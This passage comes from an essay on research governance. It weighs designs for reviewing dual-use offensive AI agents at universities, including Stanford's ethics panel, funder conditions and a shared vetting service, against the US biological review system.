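Opponents also argue that almost every agent is dual-use, so a mandatory review would spread until it covered most of computer science. Supporters can propose reviewing only a narrow list of abilities, but the history of biological review suggests that narrow rules expand. The US list grew in 2024, and a rule covering all pathogens replaced it in 2026. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, fears that the new policy will discourage infectious disease research in general, according to 虎嗅网. Severe penalties may add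 to this effect, because a researcher who could lose five years of funding for overlooking a risk has good reason to report everything or avoid the subject.

Having the rule expire unless the university renews it would limit this growth. So would an annual report on how many agents the committee reviewed, how many it restricted and how long its reviews took. The lack of such figures is one reason it is hard to tell whether the biological review system has worked.

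Delay could hurt defenders as well. Infectious disease experts similarly warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the 2026 policy's limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy allows a review within 30 days only if a department head requests it for an emergency response or work critical to national security. A committee for agents could avoid most of this harm by letting the group share its code with selected defenders during the review.

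The burden on small groups depends mainly on how many projects would trigger a review. Happe and Cito found 54 papers on tested offensive agents from about three and a half years, or roughly 15 a year worldwide. Their search missed some papers, and the field is growing, but even several times that number would give most universities less than one case a year. A university with so few cases could not in practice maintain its own committee, because the members would forget the rules between meetings and, at a small institution, might all know the principal investigator.

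### Lighter designs

Stanford University has tried a less demanding form of review, described in *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). Applicants to one of the university's main AI funding programmes also submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. Faculty from several disciplines read the statements for the projects the programme wants to fund. They can approve a project or ask for changes, and researchers receive the money only after the process is complete.

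The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The problems it raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers who had dealt with the panel felt that it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

These results suggest that researchers will tolerate a review that is short and tied to money they want. They do not show that the projects became safer, because Bernstein and colleagues measured the researchers' own impressions, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a panel that controlled their grants. The design also has a serious weakness for agents, because the review takes place when researchers apply for money, and nobody reading a proposal for ARTEMIS could have known how well it would work.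 Projects without a grant from the programme would not be reviewed at all.

Funders can reach more universities. The Bio Funders Compact, which the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) launched in 2024, encourages governments, foundations and investors to check projects for biological risks before funding them. Its founding signatories include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research. NTI's Jaime Yassif told the National Academies workshop that such checks can catch risks before the research begins, especially outside the United States. The signatories have increasingly focused on computational models.

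A funder of agent research could go further by paying most of a grant at the start, after checking the containment plan, and the rest once the group had submitted test results and a release plan. This would solve the timing problem in Stanford's design. But an offensive agent can be very cheap to build, so some groups would not need a grant. At the same workshop, the computational biologist Anthony Gitter observed that many developers of biological AI tools do not care about journals and post their work online. A funder's conditions would not affect them either.

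A vetting service shared by several universities would better address the lack of expertise. Each university would keep the one-page self-assessment and pass on only the agents that met the trigger. The service would draw reviewers from a common pool, excluding anyone from the same university or a competing project. It could also handle requests for gated copies, which few groups have time to judge. Yassif warned that independent academics and small start-ups cannot afford to build systems for managed access, and argued that governments should help pay for them.

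The service need not take much staff time. If three reviewers each spent two days on a case, 15 cases a year would take 90 working days and 50 would take 300, which is somewhat more than one full-time post. These numbers are illustrative and exclude the cost of running the agents if reviewers wanted to repeat the tests. The service would also need strict confidentiality rules, because its reviewers would see dangerous work from many groups before publication.

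| Design | When it acts | What gives it force | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's panel | Before funding | No approval, no grant | Abilities that appear later, and projects with other funding |
| Funder conditions | Before funding and before the final payment | The funder holds back money | Projects that need no grant |
| Shared vetting service | Before testing and before release | Each university agrees to follow its decisions | Agents whose developers do not report them |
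| Full copy of the biological system | From proposal to publication | Loss of funding for up to five years | Work outside federal funding, and agents that change after approval |

The shared service seems the best fit for the few agents that are both dangerous and hard to copy. A full copy of the biological system would bring heavier penalties and longer delays without better evidence that it prevents harm. But a voluntary service would probably attract mainly careful groups, so the universities would have to make the self-assessment compulsory and check a random sample of those that reported no concern, as the federal body may do in biology. A security engineer can read an agent's repository and try the software in an afternoon, so these checks could be fairly cheap.

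Universities with federal life-science funding could test a dual-use review of agents soon, since they have to set up their biological committees by January 2027. The office that handles those committees could also collect the self-assessments for agents and send the few serious cases to outside security engineers. It should ask the biologists to judge a case only when the agent is meant to work in a biological laboratory. They would know more about the danger there than the people who built the agent, and the 2026 policy does not itself require anyone to ask them about the agent's code.
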